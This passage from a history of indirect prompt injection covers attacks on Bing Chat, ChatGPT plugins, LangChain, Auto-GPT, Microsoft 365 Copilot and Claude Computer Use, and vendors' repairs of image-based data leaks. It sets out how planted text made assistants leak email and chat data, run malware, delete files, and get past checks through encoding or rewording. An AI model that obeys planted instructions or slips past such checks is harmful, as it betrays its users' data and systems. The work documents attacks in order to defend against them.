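The team ran the Bing tests reported in the paper on files stored on their own computers, because an instruction on a public page could have reached other people's chatbots. They therefore could not try the two-stage Einstein attack on Bing Chat, because it would have needed a poisoned page in the search index. So they had not shown that Bing would follow an instruction it found while searching.

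### No success rates

Neither version of the paper reports an attack success rate, although Perez and Ribeiro had already measured some for direct injection. The paper explains that a conversation is harder to score than a single output. This would require measuring how often an injection takes effect after different opening questions and whether the deception stays convincing over several replies, then repeating the tests with many prompts. The researchers left that to future work, and they also could not control the randomness in Bing's answers. They did remark that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little effort the prompts had taken.

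These are fair reasons for not putting a single number on the danger of Bing Chat, but they are less convincing for the simpler effects. The team could have opened the same page in 20 fresh sessions and counted how often Bing talked like a pirate. Without such counts, the evidence about Bing consists of screenshots of successful attacks. The team acknowledged in the preprint that some injections might work only rarely, but argued that the consequences were serious enough to justify concern anyway.

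### Instructions planted on real web pages

Other people tried what the team had avoided. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, added a line of white text to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. According to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), he later got a biography that mentioned several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". The researcher Mark Riedl hid a note on his academic profile describing himself as a time travel expert, and Willison reported that Bing repeated this when asked about him. The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* reproduced Riedl's tweet saying he had "verified" that people could leave secret messages for Bing Chat.

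Narayanan's and Riedl's notes begin with the same six words, so either one man copied the other or both copied somebody else. Nothing in the notes suggests that they were based on Greshake's demonstration. They were polite requests, while Greshake used a more elaborate text claiming that the normal assistant was offline.

Each of them reported one success, and nobody knows how many similar notes Bing ignored. But their pages were on the public web, and their pranks provided evidence that the researchers had ruled out collecting themselves. The revised paper mentions users who put instructions for Bing on their personal pages as anecdotal support for the view that the attacks would work on retrieved content.

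Greshake found that Bing Chat began to imitate the attack after reading the Vice article about it, and tried to extract the user's name. Greshake stressed that the article contained no injection, but Vice had quoted part of the original prompt, which may have been enough to trigger the behavior.

In April Willison warned that shops might hide text telling chatbots to favour their products, and in May the revised paper showed Bing Chat promoting Fujifilm cameras. The paper probably didn't take the idea from Willison, because Greshake had already written in his essay of 21 March that the team had prepared examples of this kind.

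### What the team drew on

The repository's front page opens with a warning by the writer Gwern Branwen, taken from a comment on the LessWrong thread about Bing. Branwen compared letting a model retrieve web pages to downloading "random new unsigned blobs of code from the Internet" and running them with full privileges. This is very close to the paper's argument, and Greshake's essay acknowledges that the comment came first. The quotation shows that Greshake admired the comment, but it is poor evidence that the idea came from there, because Microsoft had announced Bing Chat only 16 days before the preprint appeared and the team had probably started work by then.

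The revised paper has 82 references, and the first 33 are web pages, including news stories, product pages and posts. The preprint had a similar share, 13 of 36. Both versions cite The Verge's story on Bing's secret rules, so the Sydney leaks were part of the background to the work. Some of the attacks also used informal material. The prompt for false summaries was adapted from one on Jailbreak Chat, a website that collects jailbreaks. Another attack silenced Bing Chat by exploiting a bug that Twitter users had reported, in which the chatbot could not finish a sentence containing a certain special marker.

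Neither Goodside nor Willison appears in either list of references. Perez and Ribeiro appear in both, so a reader who followed the citations would trace prompt injection back to a workshop paper and never reach the tweets and blog post that came before it. The Decoder did credit Goodside with the discovery and Willison with the name in its report on Liu's leak. The term was probably already so familiar that it seemed to need no source. A reluctance to cite web pages doesn't explain the omission, because the team cited many of them. The citations clearly understate the influence of informal work, since the paper's central term extends Willison's.

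### What drew attention and what lasted

The early attention went to the Bing demonstration. On 1 March Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, quoted the demonstration page and called it "a really clever attack". The same day the web developer Bjarnason (2023), under the same title, wrote that the chatbot felt like "the result of a series of incredibly poor decisions". Vice put Bing in its headline and opening sentence and mentioned the mock applications later in the article. Within weeks, Roman Semenov extended the demonstration so that Bing Chat got the user to open their bank's website and guided them through a transaction.

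Because the demonstration involved a named product, reporters could also question the company behind it. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet at this point". He did not comment on whether his team had found any evidence of indirect prompt injection before Bing's launch. Microsoft would have had little reason to answer questions about an assistant that researchers had built themselves. But the preprint had been out for only six days before the demonstration was circulating, so nobody can tell how much attention it would have drawn alone.

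News of the planted notes spread further beyond the security field. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted Willison's account of Riedl's note in *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023), commenting that these were "some of the problems to actually worry about".

By October 2024, the repository had 1,819 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 120 forks (copies), so many developers evidently found it interesting. It is unclear from these counts what interested them, because the counts cover 20 months and the repository's front page links to both the Bing demonstration and the paper.

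The paper's main contribution was the term "indirect prompt injection" and a threat model that later papers could cite. In April, Willison credited Greshake's team with the term. In August, Willison (2023) called the paper "the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks I've seen yet" in *Compromising LLMs*. The demonstration's page also used and explained the term, so readers could learn it without opening the paper.

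The revised paper listed ChatGPT's plugins, which connected the chatbot to other services, among the products that Greshake and colleagues had not been able to test. When they spoke about plugins at Black Hat three months later, their example came from Johann Rehberger's blog.

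## Demonstrations against assistants that could act, 2023 to 2024

Bing Chat could mislead its users, but it had few ways to act for them. In May 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins that could read a mailbox or change a code repository. MIT Technology Review had already warned on 3 April that a hidden prompt in an email might get an AI assistant to send the attacker personal information from the victim's other messages. Greshake's team had demonstrated a similar attack, but only on an assistant they had built themselves.

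OpenAI began releasing the plugins to the public on 12 May, and within a week Johann Rehberger had published two attacks on them. Rehberger ran the red team at the games company Electronic Arts and wrote the security blog Embrace the Red.

### A joke from a video transcript

Rehberger's first target was VoxScript, a plugin that fetched the transcripts of YouTube videos so that ChatGPT could summarise them. A video's owner can edit its transcript, which few viewers read. Rehberger added instructions to the end of his own video's transcript, telling the model to announce that the injection had succeeded and then tell jokes as a genie. He asked ChatGPT about the video and posted screenshots of the result in Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. He also tried Google's Bard, which could not load the transcript and produced a made-up answer instead. On 15 May, Willison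 (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, called it the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen "in the wild".

The attack was harmless because it changed only what ChatGPT wrote. But anyone with plugin access could ask for a summary of the same video, and two people from outside the security field did so.

Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about technology, thought a red team's report of a successful injection attack on ChatGPT-4 sounded like "a bogus claim". In *Testing a Red Team’s Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4*, Losey (2023) describes trying the attack several times on 18 May and again early the next morning. The genie introduced himself and told the same joke every time, but the announcement never appeared. Losey thought somebody had patched the flaw soon afterwards, though he did not say who or how.

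Avram Piltch, the editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware, had less success with the same video. In *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, he reported that the attack worked about 20% of the time. He usually got the joke without the genie, and he never got the announcement. Piltch then edited the transcripts of some of his site's own videos. He could make ChatGPT add a joke or the lyrics of a Rick Astley song, but not print a particular sentence, use emojis, skip the summary or tell a particular kind of joke. His attempts with Video Insights, another plugin that read YouTube videos, all failed.

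Neither man said exactly how many times he tried, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI may have changed the model between their tests, or the two men may have phrased their requests differently. Both agree that the attack was real and that part of it failed. An attacker could get text into the conversation, but had much less control over what ChatGPT did with it than the screenshots suggested.

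### From a web page to the inbox

Rehberger had also noticed that text fetched by one plugin could trigger another. He had asked ChatGPT to read a web page, and the text on it made ChatGPT search for flights with Expedia's plugin. An unwanted flight search does the user little harm, so he looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier's, which could read email, files and Slack messages. Users gave it access through OAuth, a standard way to let one service use an account at another without sharing the password.

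The victim in the resulting attack had enabled two plugins, Zapier's and WebPilot, which opened web pages. The victim asked ChatGPT to read a page that contained the attacker's instructions. ChatGPT then used Zapier to fetch the latest email, summarised it in 20 words and added the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. When WebPilot opened that address, the attacker received the summary. Because ChatGPT sometimes stopped to ask for permission, the instructions also told it not to.

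Rehberger first published only a screenshot of the attack. On 19 May, Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger had withheld the planted text, but ChatGPT had described each step as it went, so readers could work out roughly what had happened. Rehberger later released the full text in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*.

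Piltch reproduced the milder version for Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He put an instruction at the end of a copy of one of the site's articles and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then wrote that he had mentioned wanting to fly from Seattle to Hawaii. It opened Expedia's plugin without asking and offered three flights, which he would still have had to book himself. This confirmed that a web page could make ChatGPT use an unrelated plugin. Piltch did not repeat the email theft, for which the main evidence is Rehberger's screenshot and Zapier's reaction.

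Zapier quickly added a confirmation step, which supports Rehberger's account because a company has little reason to change a product over an attack that doesn't work. Rehberger stressed that the user had to confirm in a way that ChatGPT could not imitate, since an attacker could have told ChatGPT to open a confirmation link in the chat. In *Trust No AI*, a paper that collects his demonstrations, Rehberger (2024) later described the step as a confirmation before sending email. A confirmation only at that point would not have stopped this attack, which read an email and leaked it through a web address.

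OpenAI put the responsibility on plugin developers. It announced that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger wrote that he felt "slightly responsible for this", though OpenAI did not credit him. He also doubted that OpenAI was enforcing the rule. Of the 445 plugins in the store, 51 used OAuth, and he found several vulnerable ones in a small sample.

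The ChatGPT plugin Chat with Code managed a user's GitHub repositories. A malicious page could make it turn all of a user's private repositories public. Rehberger published a screenshot of this attack, along with a milder page that readers could try at their own risk. Around the same time, a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue by itself, apparently by accident, while the plugin was on. The subject reached the front page of Hacker News, and Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later for acting without confirmation.

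Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such flaws at least four times with little response, so publicity probably mattered here, though the Reddit complaint may have mattered as much as his demonstration. In his August conference talk, *Prompt Injections in the Wild*, Rehberger (2023) said that many plugins were still vulnerable. OpenAI later dropped plugins. The features that replaced them let developers mark an action as consequential, which makes ChatGPT ask the user before taking it, but developers still have to remember to mark it.

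### The confused deputy and the forged request

Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a familiar attack on websites. In a CSRF attack, someone logged in to their home router might visit a hostile page in the same browser. The page can make the browser send the router a command to change its firewall. The browser attaches the user's login automatically, so the router carries out the command as if the user had sent it. The browser is called a confused deputy because it uses the user's authority on an attacker's behalf.

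ChatGPT was in the same position as the browser in a CSRF attack. The attacker had no access to the mailbox, but Zapier accepted ChatGPT's request because the user had authorised ChatGPT to make it. The comparison therefore led developers to focus on permissions, which they could change, instead of on teaching the model to recognise malicious text. It also suggested a remedy, since websites commonly prevent CSRF by requiring something that the hostile page can't supply. Zapier's confirmation step worked on the same principle.

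The comparison to CSRF was less helpful for understanding privacy risks. In ordinary CSRF, an attacker can usually make a change but can't see the reply, because browsers prevent one site from reading another's data. ChatGPT put everything it read into one conversation and could then pass it on to an attacker. Rehberger warned that even plugins that only read data were therefore at risk. A developer who followed the CSRF analogy too closely might have protected the function that deletes email but not the one that reads it.

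NVIDIA's security team gave stricter advice that summer in *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*. It recommended that a plugin requiring authorisation generally not run after any other plugin, and that each request be limited to the privileges of the least trusted person whose text had entered the prompt. David C of the NCSC adopted much the same rule as the second in 2025. Either rule would have stopped the email theft, but they would also have prevented much of what people wanted plugins for, such as reading a web page and then emailing a colleague about it.

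### Running code through LangChain

Other reports in 2023 showed that prompt injection could let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Security engineers call this remote code execution and consider it among the most serious kinds of flaw.

LangChain, the library that Greshake's team had used for its mock assistant, included ready-made components that passed a model's output to other software. One component, llm_math, answered maths questions by having the model write Python code and then running it. In NVIDIA's example, the attacker was a user of the application who, instead of asking a maths question, told the model to repeat some code exactly. llm_math then ran that code on the application developer's server. The code only displayed a file, but nearly any other Python code would have worked too.

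Someone first reported the flaw on 30 January 2023 in a public GitHub issue, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA's team found it independently. At the end of March, NVIDIA requested an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of numbered software flaws, because the flaw was severe and LangChain had no immediate remedy. The entry, which Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) reproduced in *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. Its references include GitHub issues, a proposed code change and a tweet.

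The catalogue brought these informal reports to developers who might otherwise never have seen them. The blog post *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023) began with an automatic GitHub email on 10 July, warning the post's author that a private project depended on LangChain and might be affected by a similar flaw. Ten minutes after the author finished a first draft, a second warning arrived about another LangChain flaw.

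According to that post, the critical flaw in llm_math had been public since April without an official fix, but NVIDIA wrote that LangChain had fixed it in version 0.0.141. Both may be right, because NVIDIA was referring only to the exploit its team had used, while the post's criticism was of running a model's code without isolating it.

NVIDIA also found a LangChain component that would fetch web addresses an attacker chose, and another that would run an attacker's database commands. In the second case, a prompt injection produced an SQL injection. LangChain (2023) announced on 31 July that it had moved every component with a CVE entry into a separate experimental package. It thanked Rich Harang and the rest of the NVIDIA team by name, along with three other people. The announcement is unusually clear evidence of influence because it connects the change to the CVE entries and credits people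 who helped. Developers could still install the experimental package, so the move served partly to warn them of the risk.

### Hijacking Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT was an open-source program that pursued a goal by repeatedly prompting a model, usually GPT-4, for the next step. It could search the web, write files and run code. In *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023), researchers at the security firm Positive Security asked it to summarise a website they controlled. Text on the page that was too small for a person to see got Auto-GPT to write a malicious program and run it.

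GPT-4 readily tried to follow the planted instructions but often got them wrong. The biggest obstacle was that Auto-GPT showed the model only a summary of the page, which lost the exact code. Auto-GPT copied the text of the first five links word for word, so the researchers put their instructions in a link. GPT-4 also objected to one command that programmers widely regard as unsafe, but accepted another that did the same thing. The researchers concluded that it had learned to distrust the command without understanding the danger. After about a day of adjustments, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

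By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command. But users could approve several in advance, and the researchers' video shows a trusting user doing so because Auto-GPT had described a harmless plan. The researchers also found that an attacker could change the colour of text in Auto-GPT's window, which might make a fake message look like one from the program, though they only managed to turn some text green.

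Auto-GPT could also run inside a container, which is meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. Some users probably set this up in a way that departed from the official instructions. In that setup, the attacker's program could rewrite the container's configuration file and take control of the whole machine the next time the user started Auto-GPT.

The firm reported its findings on 14 June, and the project acknowledged them the same day. A release five days later introduced another way to escape, which the firm also reported. By 28 June the developers had released version 0.4.3, which fixed both escapes and the coloured text. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), a public record of the configuration flaw, confirms that this version fixed it.

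None of these repairs stopped the hijacking itself. Positive Security lists every version of Auto-GPT as vulnerable to it if the user approves the commands. The developers could lock a file or filter out colour codes, but they had built Auto-GPT to let the text it read influence its next action.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and a link to click

Microsoft 365 Copilot worked inside Outlook, Word and other office programs, and could search a user's email and documents. In August 2024, Rehberger published an attack on it that began with an email or shared document containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Copilot about that email or document, Copilot searched for other messages without asking the user. In one demonstration, it looked for login codes sent by Slack.

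The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Microsoft had already blocked one route in Bing Chat, in which the chat window leaked data by loading an image, so Rehberger used a link. Copilot wrote the stolen text into the link's address using special characters that correspond to ordinary letters but that most programs don't display. The link looked harmless, but clicking it sent the text to the attacker. The email included an example of the encoding for Copilot to copy.

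Rehberger's method built on other people's informal work. Riley Goodside had discovered that models can read invisible characters, and researchers soon found that models can also write them. Rehberger added the connection to Copilot's search and a link. He could also make the instructions take effect only for a particular reader, such as the chief executive.

Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Copilot* includes a full timeline. On 17 January Rehberger reported only the invisible characters to Microsoft, which closed the report as low severity the next day. On 10 February he sent a complete attack that stole sales figures, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. Rehberger agreed not to present the attack at a conference in April. The attack no longer worked by early July. He spoke about it on 24 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User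 Data Risks* dates his post to 26 August.

The timeline suggests that the complete demonstration persuaded Microsoft after a description of one part had not. It doesn't show what Microsoft repaired. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, but the underlying prompt injection still worked. Microsoft did not reply when Rehberger asked for details that other companies could learn from.

Michael Bargury also demonstrated several such attacks on Copilot at the DEF CON security conference that August. In *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Willison (2024) pointed to a video in which a request to summarise an email led to data theft. Other researchers reported attacks on Slack AI and Writer, and Rehberger also attacked ChatGPT's memory. In June 2025 researchers disclosed another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, which Brodt and colleagues classify as needing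 no click.

### Claude at the keyboard

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Computer Use, which let the model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and running commands. To test whether a web page could get Claude to install malware, Rehberger set up a server running Sliver, a program that professional attackers use to control other computers, and put the matching client program on a website.

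Rehberger's first attempts, which told Claude to download the file with a typed command, failed because Claude objected to the untrusted address. He then wrote a page with one friendly sentence asking it to download a "support tool" and launch it. Claude clicked the link, searched for the file when it could not find it at first, changed its permissions so that it could run, and started it. The computer then connected to Rehberger's server, which gave him control of the computer. Embrace the Red's *ZombAIs* includes a video of the whole attack. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called it "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

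At about the same time, Jason Martin of the security firm HiddenLayer found that instructions hidden in a PDF could make Claude delete every file on the system. Martin (2024), in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, describes a user asking Claude to follow the PDF's setup instructions. When the deletion command was unencoded, Claude identified it as dangerous and stopped. Martin then encoded the command and added a claim that the computer was a test environment, and Claude ran it. He called this a confused deputy attack, as Rehberger had with plugins. HiddenLayer sells software to detect such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results, but Martin also reported the failed attempt.

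Both researchers noted that Anthropic had already warned users about prompt injection. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable to worrying command prompt injection attacks* quotes the company's advice "to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions". The demonstrations went beyond this general warning by showing how little effort an attacker needed. Rehberger's later paper records no specific fix for this attack, although it does for many of his others.

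### What one working case proves

A single success proves that an attack is possible. If a web page made ChatGPT send out an email summary once, nothing in that version reliably prevented it. This is enough to refute a claim that the product is safe, and often enough to justify a fix. Zapier added a confirmation step without needing to know how often the attack worked.

A successful demonstration doesn't show how often an attack works, because demonstrators usually try different approaches until one succeeds and then publish that one. Rehberger and Martin both mentioned failures against Claude, but neither said how often the final version worked. Positive Security gave a success rate but not the number of attempts, and the rate applies to a text that the researchers had spent a day improving. An attacker who could not test against a copy of Auto-GPT might have succeeded much less often.

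Piltch could not get ChatGPT to follow instructions in a PDF through the AskYourPDF plugin. He wondered whether the plugin was more secure, but also suspected that he just hadn't found the right formatting. About a week later, he used the same plugin on a CV to which Greshake's tool had added invisible praise from a supposed recruiter. ChatGPT quoted the praise and recommended the candidate. The earlier failure was therefore poor evidence that the plugin was secure.

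The risk to real users also depended on what they had installed and what they did. The requirements varied a great deal.

| Target | What the attacker controlled | What the victim had to do | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with VoxScript | A video's transcript | Ask for a summary | Possible patch, never explained |
| ChatGPT with Zapier | A web page | Switch on two plugins and have ChatGPT read the page | Zapier added a confirmation step |
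| ChatGPT with Chat with Code | A web page | Connect a GitHub account and have ChatGPT read the page | OpenAI removed the plugin |
| LangChain's llm_math | A question typed by the user | Offer the component to users of an application | A patch, then a separate package |
| Auto-GPT | A web page | Approve the commands, or turn approval off | Fixes for the software around the model |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email or document | Ask Copilot about it and click a link | Links apparently no longer displayed |
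| Claude Computer Use | A web page or PDF | Let Claude open it | A warning issued in advance |

Nobody published how many ChatGPT users had both WebPilot and Zapier switched on, or how many Copilot users would have clicked, so the number of possible victims is unknown. The effort required of the attacker is clearer in a few cases. Positive Security spent a day on its text, and the page that succeeded against Claude was a single sentence. Piltch argued that even a 10% success rate would be worthwhile for a thief who could reach enough people. That is true if each attempt takes little effort and failures go unnoticed, but some failures are easy to notice, as when ChatGPT describes the planted instructions to its user.

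*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) later tested agents in simulated workplaces and found that the success of attacks depended on the setting. Attacks planted in the data that agents read succeeded 18% of the time in finance and 3.6 times as often in legal work. The finance attacks relied on web pages, which the agents were less inclined to trust, whereas legal agents had to rely on case notes and internal memos that looked much like the planted ones. The tests also recorded whether agents that resisted an attack went on to finish their task. Claude usually did, while GPT models tended either to obey the attacker or to abandon the task. A demonstrator trying to show a successful attack would have counted both finishing the task and abandoning it as failures.

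In 2025 Rehberger attacked OpenHands, an agent from a different developer, with exactly the text that had worked on Claude. Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that the attack succeeded. Two products are too few to show that the weakness is general, but the result makes it less likely that the first success depended on some peculiarity of Anthropic's test version.

A trend drawn from individual cases can also mislead. Brodt and colleagues listed 36 attacks and studies by date and concluded that attacks had grown steadily more elaborate since 2023. Their list has only three entries for 2023 and leaves out that year's plugin, LangChain and Auto-GPT demonstrations. The first listed attack that runs code on a victim's computer is against Claude in October 2024, but Positive Security had done the same with Auto-GPT sixteen months earlier.

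## One flaw followed through to repair: the image leak, 2023 to 2026

In the image leak, a chat window loads a picture from a web address that contains the user's private data. A fix for this leak had forced Rehberger to use a link instead when he attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot. The leak worked on several leading chatbots in 2023, and between April and September of that year Rehberger reported it to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with similar demonstrations. It therefore allows a fairer comparison of vendors than attacks on unrelated products do.

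### How a picture carries data out

Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation for bold text, lists, links and images. To display an image, the model writes the image's web address in Markdown, and the chat window fetches the file. The address can include extra text after the file name, which the server receives with the request. Websites use this text for things like search terms, but an attacker can use it to collect data.

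1. The attacker plants instructions in something the victim's assistant will read, such as a web page or a shared document.
2. The model follows the instructions. It finds private text in the conversation and adds it to the end of an image address on the attacker's server.
3. The chat window converts the Markdown into web page code, and the browser requests the image immediately.
4. The attacker's server records the full address, including the private text, and returns a picture.

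Unlike the link in Greshake's Bing Chat demonstration, an image needs no click, and it can be a single transparent pixel that the user never notices.

### Samoilenko's post and Rehberger's reports

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a website that secretly adds instructions to any text a visitor copies. If the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the answer includes an invisible image that leaks part of the conversation. The instructions could also make ChatGPT add the image to all its later answers. Samoilenko built a site where readers could generate such a prompt and watch their own data arrive.

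Samoilenko reported that the prompts sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers varied, and that leaking passwords was very difficult, although leaking the user's earlier messages or code was easy. Samoilenko thought the attack combined several tricks without exploiting any vulnerability, but still advised OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from displaying Markdown images.

The post's few references include Willison's tweets and the preprint by Greshake and colleagues, so a formal paper was part of the background to this demonstration. On 14 April, Willison (2023) shared the demonstration with a wider audience in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, calling it an "ingenious" way to steal data.

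Rehberger found the same leak independently a few days after Samoilenko, and told Microsoft on 8 April and OpenAI on 9 April. He warned OpenAI that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely, without a user having to paste in the attacker's text. According to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), OpenAI answered that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. In May he demonstrated the remote attack with a web page that, when opened by a plugin, made ChatGPT leak a secret the user had typed earlier.

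### How long the repairs took

Microsoft treated what Rehberger reported as a flaw. In his demonstration, text on a web page took control of Bing Chat and, after two more exchanges, made it leak a summary of the conversation and a secret from the page. A comment or an advertisement could have delivered the attack. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat* records that on 15 June 2023 Microsoft told him of a fix. Rehberger later dated the fix to May 2023 in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft may have made the change in May and told him in June, but *Bing Chat* is more precise and was written closer to the events.

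Anthropic validated Rehberger's report on Claude in six days and closed it eight days later, according to Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

| Product | Reported | Repaired | Time taken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | At most 68 days | Images load only from a few Bing domains |
| ChatGPT website | 9 April 2023 | By 21 December 2023, in part | At most 256 days | OpenAI's server checks each address |
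| Claude website | 12 July 2023 | By 26 July 2023 | At most 14 days | The user clicks to show an image |
| Google Vertex AI | 30 August 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | At most 50 days | Not described |
| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | At most 30 days | Apparently a filter on addresses |
| Google NotebookLM | By early December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 | More than 132 days | Not described |

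Nearly all these dates come from Rehberger's blog, and some show only the latest a repair could have been made. Google confirmed its repairs to Bard and Vertex AI when he asked, so they may have been in place for weeks by then. The risk also varied by product. In Vertex AI, a service for developers, the victim generally had to paste in the hostile text, and Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that Google rated the flaw high impact but low likelihood.

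Anthropic repaired the leak in two weeks by adding a "Show Image" button. A user might still click the button, but the leak was no longer automatic. OpenAI took eight months, though it could have added a button too, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

Google's speed varied by product. It accepted the Vertex AI report within 22 minutes but left the leak in NotebookLM, a research assistant, unfixed for more than four months. According to Embrace the Red, Google fixed the leak in Colab, its tool for writing and running code, before the assistant there could read users' notebooks, which would have made the leak serious. Anthropic had to fix an image leak again in Claude's iOS app in late 2024.

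### Trusted domains and their loopholes

Microsoft's repair used a content security policy, a list that a website sends with a page to tell the browser the only domains from which it may load images. This is much stronger than telling the model not to leak data, because a planted instruction can change what the model writes but not what the browser allows. Bing's list still included four of its own domains, partly so that the chatbot could display pictures it had created.

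When Rehberger attacked Bard, it already had a policy limiting where images could load from, but the policy allowed any address under google.com. Google also lets people publish small programs, called Apps Scripts, under that domain. He wrote one that recorded every request in a Google Doc, and the browser allowed requests to it because of its Google address. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* reports that the planted text took him ten tries and had to include examples for Bard to copy. Google left the policy unchanged and seems to have started filtering data out of image addresses.

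Willison has collected later cases of the same problem. In 2025, researchers bought an expired domain that Salesforce's policy still listed and received customers' data there. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store text sent in its address. In EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers used an allowed Teams address that forwarded requests to any other server. They also got past a filter on links and images with a less common Markdown syntax that Microsoft had overlooked.

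A policy can therefore fail because of a change or an oversight on any domain it trusts. Not displaying outside images at all is safer. In June 2025 Google wrote that Gemini did not display them, and that EchoLeak's image leak therefore did not apply to it. This shows that Google's security staff were checking Gemini against an attack demonstrated on a competitor's product, but not that EchoLeak prompted Gemini's rule against displaying outside images.

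### OpenAI's check on each address

Rehberger's conference slides from August 2023 listed Bing Chat as fixed, Claude as mitigated and ChatGPT as "won't fix". In November OpenAI let paying customers build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and share them. Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked for the player's email address and password, and sent them to his server through a hidden image. OpenAI's automatic review rejected the first version, which contained words such as "steal", but accepted a slightly reworded one.

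He reported the malicious GPT on 13 November. Embrace the Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* reports that OpenAI closed the case two days later as "Not Applicable" and left two follow-up messages unanswered. SecurityWeek dates his public demonstration to 12 December. He then showed live, on a consenting victim, that the attack still worked. The next day, he noticed that the ChatGPT website had begun checking image addresses.

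Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website now sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which checked whether it was safe. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tested 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine got through. He could not tell why the address for "a" passed while the one for "d" failed, but he leaked the word "hi" one letter at a time. The iOS app had no such check. On 21 December, Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the solution "half-baked" and predicted that attackers would hide data in file names or subdomains.

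The security firm Imperva later reported in *From ChatBot To SpyBot* that url_safe accepted an address if the same text had already appeared in what the user supplied. This is a sensible rule, because an address written before the model saw a secret cannot contain that secret. But the user's saved instructions also counted, so an attacker who had tampered with them could list one address per character in advance. The check also accepted a domain name with nothing after it, so an attacker could buy a domain for each character, at a dollar or two each.

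Other researchers found trusted domains that could receive data. Bing's search results use links on bing.com that redirect to the sites it lists, and url_safe always approved bing.com. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (Tenable, 2025) explains that an attacker only needed to get a site into Bing's results. Tenable, a security firm, reported this to OpenAI on 10 December 2024 and asked for updates six times over the next three months. OpenAI acknowledged the report and added someone to the conversation, but Tenable published its advisory with the problem unresolved.

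Rehberger had reported several ways around url_safe in October 2024, and some still worked in August 2025. One used windows.net, a domain where Microsoft's customers can rent storage and read its access logs. By then the same leak could expose more, because ChatGPT included details of recent conversations in its hidden instructions. His Embrace the Red post *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* showed that a malicious PDF could steal those details.

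### An index of public addresses

Around August 2025 OpenAI made changes that stopped the attacks Rehberger had shown. It was also fixing a related leak, ShadowLeak, found by the security firm Radware. Instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send private data out from OpenAI's own servers. Because the request didn't come from the user's browser, no restriction on the chat window could have stopped it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the agent blocking two earlier attempts, first a plain request to send out personal data and then a disguised one. Radware reported the leak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told the firm of a fix on 3 September.

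ChatGPT would now no longer add anything to a web address it had received. Radware's researchers got around this by supplying a complete address for every letter and digit, so that ChatGPT could leak a secret one character at a time by opening the matching addresses in order. They reported the attack on 26 September, and according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI published a paper on leaks through web addresses and a shorter post for general readers. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company rejected a list of trusted sites. Reputable sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to ignore them. OpenAI instead uses a crawler, a program that browses the public web as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT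 automatically opens an address only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise it tries another site or shows the user a warning.

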